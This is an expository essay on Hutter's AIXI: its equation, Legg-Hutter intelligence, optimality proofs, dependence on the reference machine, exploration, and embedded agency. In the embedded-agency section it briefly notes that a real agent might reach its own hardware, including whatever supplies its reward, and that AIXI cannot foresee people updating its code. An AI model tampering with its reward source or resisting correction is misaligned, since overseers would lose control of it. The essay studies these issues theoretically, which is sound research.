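| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward in cycle k |
| m | The last cycle of the agent's life |
| U | A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program |
| q | A program that might be the environment |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The total weight of the programs that would respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly these observations and rewards |
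| rₖ + … + rₘ | All the reward from now until the end |
| Σ(oₖrₖ) | A sum over the possible percepts, which does the averaging |
| max(aₘ) | The value of the best last action, given everything that came before it |
| argmax(aₖ) | The action that gives the highest value, instead of the value itself |

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. In the two-lever example, suppose the agent has five pulls and has made none yet. If it starts with the right lever, two futures are possible. In one, the lever gives a reward and the agent stays with it for a total of 5. Only the 5-bit program produces this future, which contributes 5 × 1/32 to the sum. In the other, the lever gives nothing and the agent earns 2 from four pulls on the left. Only the 3-bit program produces this future, which contributes 2 × 1/8. The sum is 13/32. If the agent always pulls left, it earns 2.5 under both programs,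 for a sum of 2.5 × 5/32 = 12.5/32. The agent therefore pulls the right lever.

The equation has no separate step for learning. It drops any program that fails to reproduce the entire history from the first cycle on. The remaining weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number would leave the best action unchanged. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give a still shorter definition. They define AIXI as the best policy in a single mixture of all the environments, weighted by the prior.

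Hutter describes the theory as complete and free of parameters. That is nearly right, but someone still has to choose the computer U, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the lifetime *m*. An example from Legg and Hutter shows how much the lifetime can matter. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up only at cycle 640, so which of them is better depends on when the counting stops. (No computer can evaluate the equation exactly, so it defines an agent without being a program for one.)

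### What AIXI adds to the textbook's agent

The agent, the percept, the policy and the goal of maximising expected total reward all predate Hutter. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* first works out what an agent should do when it knows the probabilities, and comments that "there is nothing remarkable in this section". This agent is Russell and Norvig's rational agent with summed reward as its utility.

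Hutter added a starting point for an agent that doesn't know the probabilities. Russell and Norvig leave an agent's built-in knowledge to its designer, so two rational agents with the same percepts can act differently. In Hutter's view, this makes the agent perspective "only a framework", though it brings some order to the field. AIXI's designer supplies the universal prior instead of a description of the task environment. Once U and the other choices are settled, the equation determines every action except when there are ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes the result as Russell's rational agent that must also be an ideal scientist, who starts with every hypothesis and discards those that fail.

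Starting without knowledge has drawbacks for AIXI. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. It would have to learn to see, speak and move from nothing, and without a teacher to guide it with rewards, it would run out of battery. It would also have no built-in logic. Hutter thinks AIXI would learn to reason logically if that brought in reward, and that it would also be creative, but in 2012 most such claims still lacked proofs.

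AIXI unifies AI in a stricter sense than the textbook did, because a single formula specifies behaviour in every computable environment. But like the textbook's definition, the formula doesn't help an engineer build a system that recognises faces.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence itself. After reviewing many informal definitions, they proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version gives every policy π a score:

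Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can never exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. The cap stops an environment from dominating the score by giving huge rewards. It also removes the need to choose a lifetime for the agent.

To apply this to the lever machine with ten pulls, we divide all the rewards by ten so that the total stays within 1. The policy of always pulling left has a value of 0.5 under both programs, so these two environments add 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078, to its score. Trying the right lever first has a value of 0.45 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 5-bit one, which adds 0.45/8 + 1/32, or about 0.088.

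Legg and Hutter checked that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in the rest. An agent that only records which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity almost everywhere. This agent fails when the reward depends on alternating between two actions, because it doesn't remember its previous action. An agent with a slightly longer memory succeeds at that task, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. For example, the agent that looks ahead will climb a playground slide, which brings no immediate reward, in order to enjoy sliding down. Legg and Hutter admit that more complex agents are usually hard to compare in this way.

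Like Russell and Norvig's standard of rationality, the measure depends on whether a choice was a good bet, not on whether it turned out well. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player who has won $10 every time by saying yes makes the intelligent choice by saying it again, even though the questioner responds this time by shooting the player.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, because a policy's score is its expected reward under the prior, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes that expected reward. This holds as long as the score and AIXI use the same weights and count reward in the same way. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

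The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible is therefore only as convincing as the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems fair. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests mark 10 as the right answer after 2, 4, 6, 8, which is good evidence that people consider a preference for simplicity intelligent, but much weaker evidence that an environment should lose exactly half its weight for every extra bit of complexity.

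### What Hutter proved

In his 2000 paper, Hutter promised "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but admitted that it was difficult to prove this rigorously or even to say in what sense it was true. The central statement in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", is still a claim and not a theorem.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The lever machine with ten pulls illustrates this.

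| Policy | Total if right pays 0 | Total if right pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 5 | 5 |
| Try right once, then adapt | 4.5 | 10 |
| Always pull right | 0 | 10 |

Always pulling right is not Pareto optimal, because pulling right once and then adapting does just as well in one environment and better in the other. The other two policies are Pareto optimal, because each does better than the other in one environment.

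Hutter's proof in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* takes only a few lines. Suppose some policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so this policy's weighted average would be higher than AIXI's. But AIXI's average is the highest possible, so no such policy exists. The same argument works for any positive weights, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Solomonoff's. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement. He also proved a stronger version, in which another policy's weighted gains over AIXI can never exceed its weighted losses. In the table, switching from exploring to always pulling left gains 0.5 with a weight of 0.8 and loses 5 with a weight of 0.2, so the weighted gain is 0.4 and the weighted loss is 1.

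The other main result extends Solomonoff's theorem to an agent that acts. AIXI's predictions become accurate, but only along the path it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. An agent with three pulls at the lever machine will choose left each time and predict every payment perfectly, but it will never find out whether the right lever would have paid twice as much.

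No agent can do well in every environment, so Hutter could not prove that AIXI does. In one of his examples, the agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. Which action leads to heaven depends on which of two environments the agent is in. The agent cannot tell before it chooses, so any policy that is certain to reach heaven in one environment is certain to reach hell in the other.

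Hutter's positive result about learning is therefore conditional. If a single policy would eventually earn the best possible average reward in every environment in a class, then a Bayesian agent whose prior covers just that class will too. This applies to lever machines, for example, since an agent that makes a bad pull can always try the other lever later. It does not apply to AIXI, whose prior covers all computable environments, including heaven and hell.

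Even where success is possible, it can take a very long time. Suppose one of 2²⁰ codes (about a million) opens a lock, and the only feedback is whether the lock opens. Whatever order an agent tries the codes in, the right one could be last, after about a million failures. A predictor's errors grow roughly in proportion to the complexity of the source, but here an agent's errors can double with every bit added to the code. Hutter argues that this isn't a flaw in AIXI, because no unbiased agent could do better. That is reasonable, but AIXI still has no useful guarantee about how fast it learns.

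He also hoped to show that AIXI's wrong decisions would become rare in every relevant environment, with each decision judged from the situation the agent was then in. This test is fairer because it counts choosing hell as a single mistake. Leike and Hutter cite work by Laurent Orseau showing that AIXI does not eventually act as well as the best policy in every computable environment. Catt's thesis therefore goes too far when it reports a proof that AIXI does so in any environment in its class.

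AIXI is still optimal in one sense, which Hutter had already suggested as a fallback. Statisticians who study slot machines with unknown odds often assume a prior over the odds and call the policy with the highest expected winnings optimal, without requiring it to win on every machine. AIXI is optimal in the same way. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, wrote that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in each individual environment. This guarantee concerns an average that the prior defines, and Leike and Hutter have shown that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI behave very poorly.

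## Does AIXI's optimality depend on an arbitrary choice of prior?

AIXI has the highest expected reward under a universal prior, but there are infinitely many universal priors because program lengths depend on the reference machine, the computer U in Hutter's equation. A program that takes 3 bits on one reference machine may take 5 or 5,000 bits on another.

In the two-lever example, the left lever always gave a reward of 0.5, and the right lever gave a reward of 1 only if the longer of two programs was running, which had a probability of 0.2. A machine that swapped the codes of these two programs would be just as universal, and neither machine is obviously the correct one. With the codes swapped, the probability would be 0.8, and an agent with a single pull would choose the right lever instead of the left.

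### Why prediction survives a bad choice

Solomonoff's predictor can still predict well with a poor reference machine. If a deterministic program generates a sequence of bits, the predictor makes at most as many errors as the shortest such program has bits. If that program has 100 bits on one machine, and a second machine needs a 500-bit interpreter to run it, the limit rises from 100 errors to at most 600. The extra errors can matter in a short sequence, but in an infinite one the error rate still falls to zero.

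The predictor recovers from a bad reference machine because it sees the next bit even when it guessed wrong. AIXI learns only about the actions it takes, so a bad reference machine can severely harm its performance, as Leike and Hutter showed.

### A prior that forbids exploring

Add a third program to the lever example. Under this program the left lever still pays 0.5, but a single pull of the right lever ends all reward forever. Give it 90% of the prior, and divide the other 10% between the original two programs in the same proportions as before. If the agent has *m* pulls, always pulling left earns 0.5*m*. Trying the right lever first has an expected total of

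0.1 × (0.6*m* − 0.4),

which is less than 0.5*m* for every *m*. With a thousand pulls, the totals are about 60 and 500. The agent therefore never tries the right lever. It can't learn its way out either, because all three programs predict the same payments from the left lever, and the 90% never changes. If the right lever would in fact pay 1 every time, the agent earns half of what it could and never finds out.

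The third program can have this effect with far less than 90% of the prior. If its share is *w*, exploring is worthwhile only when (1 − *w*)(0.6*m* − 0.4) is more than 0.5*m*. Once *w* reaches one sixth, exploring is not worthwhile however long the lifetime is.

Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic, and they prove that one exists for any computable policy. They construct an environment that behaves as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy can never observe evidence against this environment. The resulting prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment positive weight.

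AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects future reward above a small threshold, which the designer of the prior can set as low as they like. Below that threshold, the agent has little to lose by deviating. In the lever example with many pulls left, it would try the right lever only if the left one gave a reward of less than about 0.02.

The policy can be bad. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, which is enough to keep a dogmatic AIXI following it, even though tossing a coin would earn an average of 1/2.

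### A prior that makes all actions equal

Leike and Hutter's other example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles. Their machine treats the first *m* bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each cycle. In each cycle, the machine passes the agent's action to the rest of the program if the bit is 0, and the opposite action if it is 1.

All keys are equally probable, so the agent's situation is the same as if a coin toss before each pull decided whether to swap the levers. With the original two lever programs and ten pulls, every policy now has an expected total of 3.5, whereas the best policy previously had 5.6. Since every policy is optimal, AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

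This prior is less worrying than the dogmatic one. The machine has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and its designer has to build it for one particular lifetime. Solomonoff's predictor would also struggle on it at first, because a limit of more than *m* errors allows all of the first *m* guesses to be wrong.

### Two optimality results lose their force

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal still stands, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. With only two possible lever machines, always pulling right was not Pareto optimal, because the policy that pulls right once and then adapts beat it. This changes if there is a third possible machine, on which the right lever gives a reward of 0 on the first pull and 1 on every later pull, but any pull of the left lever ends all reward. Over ten pulls on this machine, always pulling right gets a total reward of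 9. The adaptive policy gets 0 on the first pull, switches to the left lever and gets nothing after that, so it no longer beats always pulling right.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose a rival does at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one. At some point the two must choose different actions after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever for the given policy's action and zero forever for any other. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy has such environments, which Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments".

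Legg-Hutter intelligence, the expected reward of a policy across all computable environments, depends just as heavily on the reference machine. AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score if it uses a suitably dogmatic machine that differs from the one used for the score. The same AIXI can also score badly if the score's machine changes. For example, the new machine could put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action would score at least 0.999.

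For any computable policy, some universal machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. This includes Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter had ranked below a very simple learner, and a policy of doing nothing. Requiring the machine to be universal is therefore not enough to rule out absurd rankings, though these results don't show that a typical universal machine produces them.

### Looking for a natural machine

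Even if nobody would choose a dogmatic machine on purpose, excluding such machines requires a rule for recognising them. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some familiar machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. This would limit how many complicated environments the chosen machine could make artificially simple.

The indifference prior does badly on this test if the agent has a long lifetime, because one of the interpreters needs *m* bits. The dogmatic prior does much better because both of its interpreters can be short. The dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only about 4 bits to leave 10% of the weight for the original prior. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but a policy like "always pull left" has a short description. The designer also still has to choose a familiar machine to use for comparison.

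In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid an arbitrary choice of universal machine. He treated the machines as simulating one another, with simulations more probable when they needed shorter interpreters. He then looked for a stable distribution over machines that would measure how natural each one is. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful", because no such distribution exists.

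### The agent gives up exploring under any prior

Even with a natural machine, AIXI would not learn to act well in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for agents that live forever and give later rewards less weight. In the limit, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent does as well as the best policy could from its current situation, in every environment in the class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to do so only on average over time. An agent that pulls the worse of two levers on pulls 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on meets only the weak standard, because it never stops making these mistakes but makes only 20 of them in the first million pulls.

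Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of Orseau's proof that it doesn't. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and an exploratory action starts a run of zero rewards that covers nearly all of the future that the agent gives weight to. If the agent kept exploring, it would learn to predict almost no reward from each attempt. The probability it assigns to the true environment, where the safe action gives 0.5, would also stay above some fixed positive number. The agent would therefore come to expect less reward from exploring than from the safe action, so at some point it must stop exploring for good.

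A second environment is identical up to that point, but exploring after it leads to the maximum reward. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it stays with the safe action and from then on falls short of the best policy by half the maximum reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It applies to every agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior over all computable environments, so no choice of reference machine avoids it.

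### Adding exploration

The usual fix is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a deterministic policy can meet the strong standard, and Leike and Hutter listed that standard as impossible. Agents that randomise can do better, because they can explore less and less often without ever stopping. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* will explore about 14 times on average in its first million steps, and infinitely many times if it runs forever.

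In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this idea to design Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq mostly acts like AIXI, but it sometimes goes on an "expedition" of one or more steps. The more it expects an expedition to change its beliefs, the more likely it is to start one. In the dogmatic lever example, pulling the left lever again would teach Inq nothing. Pulling the right lever and then the left would reveal which of the three programs is running, an expected gain of about 0.54 bits of information. Inq will therefore try the right lever sooner or later.

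There is only a finite amount to learn, so the expeditions become rare and Inq spends almost all its time earning reward. It meets the strong standard in every computable environment, provided it does not plan further and further ahead over time. This guarantee holds for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight and leaves a finite total amount to learn, so a bad reference machine can only delay Inq in meeting the standard.

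Other agents explore in different ways, and each has drawbacks of its own.

- A knowledge-seeking agent, another of Orseau's ideas, chooses whatever it expects to teach it most. It learns its environment thoroughly but ignores reward. Telling it to switch to earning reward once it knows enough doesn't work, because it can't tell when that is.
- BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, has bursts of knowledge-seeking whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. It meets the weak standard if the agent's planning horizon does not grow too fast.
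- Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for a while, and then draws again. In the dogmatic example, each draw has a 2% chance of sending the agent to the right lever, so it has an 87% chance of trying it within 100 draws. The probability that it is acting badly falls to zero, but it can still make infinitely many mistakes.
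- An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable plausible environment were the real one. It would pull the right lever immediately. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that optimism meets the weak standard only in a restricted set of environments.
- Kim and Lee add random actions at a fixed rate to Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts the value of its own actions. They do this partly because an earlier proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. Their agent gets close to the best policy but never quite reaches it, since it never stops acting at random.

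Extra exploration can lose an agent much of its reward even where nothing is dangerous. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever gets 1 less in total than the best policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calculates that Thompson sampling tries about half of the other levers before it finds the right one, so it gets about 50 less.

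### The danger of trying everything

In the dogmatic lever example, an agent that explores anyway accepts what it believes is a 90% risk of losing all future reward. If that belief is true, AIXI was right to stay with the left lever. Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalize the loss, because after the disaster every action is equally bad, so any action is optimal. How the agent performs in any finite period doesn't matter either, so it could act badly for its first billion years and still be asymptotically optimal.

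Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry, assuming that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything, since something it has neglected might have become better. For any event, it will eventually either cause the event or lose any recurring chance of causing it. If the event is its own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated.

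Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can undo every mistake. That is reasonable for a lever machine or a board game that can be restarted, but not for a robot near a cliff. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor. It defers to the mentor less and less often, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it requires a mentor who knows which levers are safe to pull.

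### Is AIXI still a gold standard?

Defenders of AIXI can accept all these results and treat them as research problems. On their view, every agent must start with some knowledge, and a reference machine encodes some, just as any language makes some ideas quicker to express than others. On this view, an agent that thinks exploring would be fatal is also right not to explore. It can still learn from a teacher. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* supports this with the result that an agent like AIXI can learn to act optimally from the history of another policy that explores enough. In the dogmatic example, one demonstration in which the right lever gave a reward of 1 would refute both of the other programs.

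This is a good defence of AIXI's behaviour, but accepting it means giving up much of what AIXI was supposed to add to Russell and Norvig's agent, whose designer supplies its built-in knowledge. If the reference machine is built-in knowledge, AIXI's designer also supplies it, in a form that is harder to inspect than a list of facts about the task.

Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", but conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence. That seems right. Once someone has chosen a machine and a way of weighting future reward, AIXI defines the best possible policy, and one can measure other agents against it. But two researchers who choose different machines can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and the theory gives no way to decide which ranking is right. Genewein and colleagues accordingly list the universal prior among AIXI's core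 assumptions.

Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the prior, but it is a poor replacement for standards that do, because an agent can satisfy it by ruining its own chances of future reward. Researchers have not yet found a prior-independent standard that a sensible designer would want a general agent to meet. Hutter and others have nevertheless continued to build on AIXI. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend it to agents that must predict themselves as well as their surroundings, and suggest that the result could become a gold standard for agents that learn alongside one another.

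## Can AIXI describe an agent that is part of its own world?

The universal prior covers every computable environment, but none of them contains AIXI itself. In Hutter's equation, only the environment is a program, and AIXI computes its actions outside that program. The textbook's diagram separates agent and environment in the same way.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures a barrier between agent and world with two slits, one for percepts and one for actions. Nothing else gets through, so nothing in the world can read the agent's program, alter it or destroy it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such an agent "dualistic" and compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. A real AI program runs on a computer that is part of the world, which makes it an embedded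 agent. Other things in the world can model it, change it or switch it off, and it may be able to reach its own hardware, including whatever supplies its reward.

### What the barrier leaves out

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning a room is worth 10, that knocking over a drum of waste is worth −30, and that radiation makes the robot do the second instead of the first on half its visits. The average visit is worth

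0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10,

so the robot should stay out. AIXI would go in. It predicts the results of its actions but plans the actions themselves, so it values the visit at 10. An accident teaches it what happens when a drum falls over, but nothing about how likely it is to knock one over. Wyeth expects it to keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

AIXI can learn about some kinds of damage. If a faulty motor turns the command "lift" into a shove, the fault is in the environment, and AIXI can discover it like any other fact. It can also predict that its rewards will stop. But none of its hypotheses describes a change in the calculation that chooses its actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that AIXI cannot predict even in principle that people will update its source code.

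AIXI also cannot represent itself, because it is incomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can even produce guesses that always eventually settle on AIXI's choice, although this is possible for an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best.

Soares shows that limiting the computing power doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a predictor considers 1,000 programs and runs each for a million steps per turn. The predictor then needs about a billion steps per turn. A program that simulates a world containing this predictor needs at least that many, so it is not one of the 1,000, and the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence.

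AIXI also cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) note in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player predicts heads, it shows heads. A second player who foresees this shows tails, so the first player's prediction was wrong. Both can predict correctly only if each is equally likely to show either side, and then they can predict only the odds. Two AIXIs cannot arrive at even these predictions by reasoning about each other, since neither has the other among its hypotheses.

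### Predicting actions as well as percepts

Critics often asserted that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but rarely proved it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove this for the most direct modification of AIXI, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it has to predict its own actions as well. A program therefore also gains weight by correctly predicting what the agent did, whereas in ordinary AIXI only percepts change the programs' relative weights.

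They test it on a very simple environment, which gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. They prove that on some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the next reward. On infinitely many turns, the probability it gives to the correct reward stays below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, after a hundred such turns the probability it gave to the whole run of correct rewards is below 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and it keeps falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because this environment is one of its hypotheses and starts with a fixed positive weight.

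The proof assumes that an adversary chooses a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices also come from outside its hypotheses, but they don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence.

The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 is a partial fix, because joint AIXI then eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. In the failure above, the missing probability must therefore have gone to the possibility that no reward would arrive at all, rather than to the wrong reward. It is not known whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

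These results establish less than the critics had alleged. They show that one variant can fail to predict under hostile conditions, but not that it would behave badly, and they don't cover radiation or damaged memory.

### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the barrier altogether, in two steps. Their space-embedded agent keeps its program and memory in the environment, which can rewrite both, but a separate machine of unlimited power still runs the program. For their space-time-embedded agent, the environment does the computing too. Its value is

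V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is everything in the agent's part of the world at step *t*, including its program. ρ is the probability that the world produces that state after the earlier ones, u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step *t*. The formula contains no separate actions or percepts. The only choice is the initial program, which the designer selects from programs up to some maximum length.

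Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent is a pattern of cells, and it scores 1 for every step that a part called its heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. If one arrives every 1,000 steps on average, an unprotected heart lasts about 1,000 steps, while the heart of an agent that deflects nine gliders out of ten lasts about 10,000. With enough cells, the best agent might have to learn about its surroundings to survive.

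This is close to bounded optimality, except that the machine is part of the environment. The designer no longer has to set a time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. The agent can also die. But the designer has to supply ρ, a description of how the world works, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about it. Soares objects that supplying ρ assumes much of what an embedded agent is supposed to learn. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt seems fair, because the formula defines the best program without explaining how that program would reason about itself.

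### Oracles and the grain of truth

The problem of agents that predict one another is older than AIXI. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents use strategies from that set.

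Small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent betrays, and then betray forever. A player who is nearly sure that the opponent will first betray at round 10 does best to betray from round 9, and that strategy is also in the set. But the set leaves out almost every other strategy. The set of all computable strategies is much larger, but a best response to an unknown member of it may be incomputable and therefore outside the set.

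Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, offer a possible solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is this program more than 50% likely to print heads?" It answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 50%. The programs it is asked about can also consult it, even about themselves.

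Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to print heads than tails, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints tails, and if it always answers no, the program always prints heads, so the oracle is wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints heads with a probability of exactly 50%. The oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case, so there is no contradiction.

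Fallenstein and colleagues gave AIXI's hypotheses access to such an oracle. The resulting agent is no more powerful than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain agents as powerful as it is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, correcting and completing a 2016 solution. The paper's set of strategies contains every computable strategy and best responses for every reasonable prior over the set.

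They prove two main results about how such players behave.

- If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.
- If they don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, they can use Thompson sampling. The probability that each is playing a nearly best response then approaches 1.

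Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if a tiny random amount is added to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, the two sides of the coin are almost never worth exactly the same to a player. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem partly because their theory doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides worth exactly the same.

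Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated. A program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, though it cannot determine how close the approximation is. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and all the agents have to share one oracle, which coordinates their beliefs about one another. More than one such oracle is possible, so choosing one is a further assumption, rather like choosing AIXI's reference machine. Agents built by different people would have no obvious reason to use the same oracle.

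### Choosing when you can predict yourself

An agent that can predict its own actions may have trouble choosing between them. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, the expected value of taking the $10 is conditional on an event with probability zero, so the usual formula gives 0/0.

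The problem gets worse when the agent reasons by logical proof. Suppose the agent knows its own program and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger, and otherwise takes the $10. One such statement is "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0".

1. If the agent proves this statement, it takes the $5.
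2. The first half is then true, because the agent does get $5.
3. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition always is.
4. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can work this out.
5. By a theorem of Martin Löb, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so thinking for longer doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant leave this as one of several open problems for embedded agents, along with how an agent can model a world larger than itself, build a more intelligent successor it can trust, and keep its own subsystems from working against it.

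The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues make use of self-prediction. Their hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent as well as its surroundings, and reflective oracles supply the grain of truth. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, and a lone betrayer gets 5 while the other gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, its expected rewards are

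cooperate: 3*p*
betray: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, and *p* is 1 for exact copies. The universal prior supports this reasoning because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take roughly 1,000 bits less to describe than two unrelated programs of that length.

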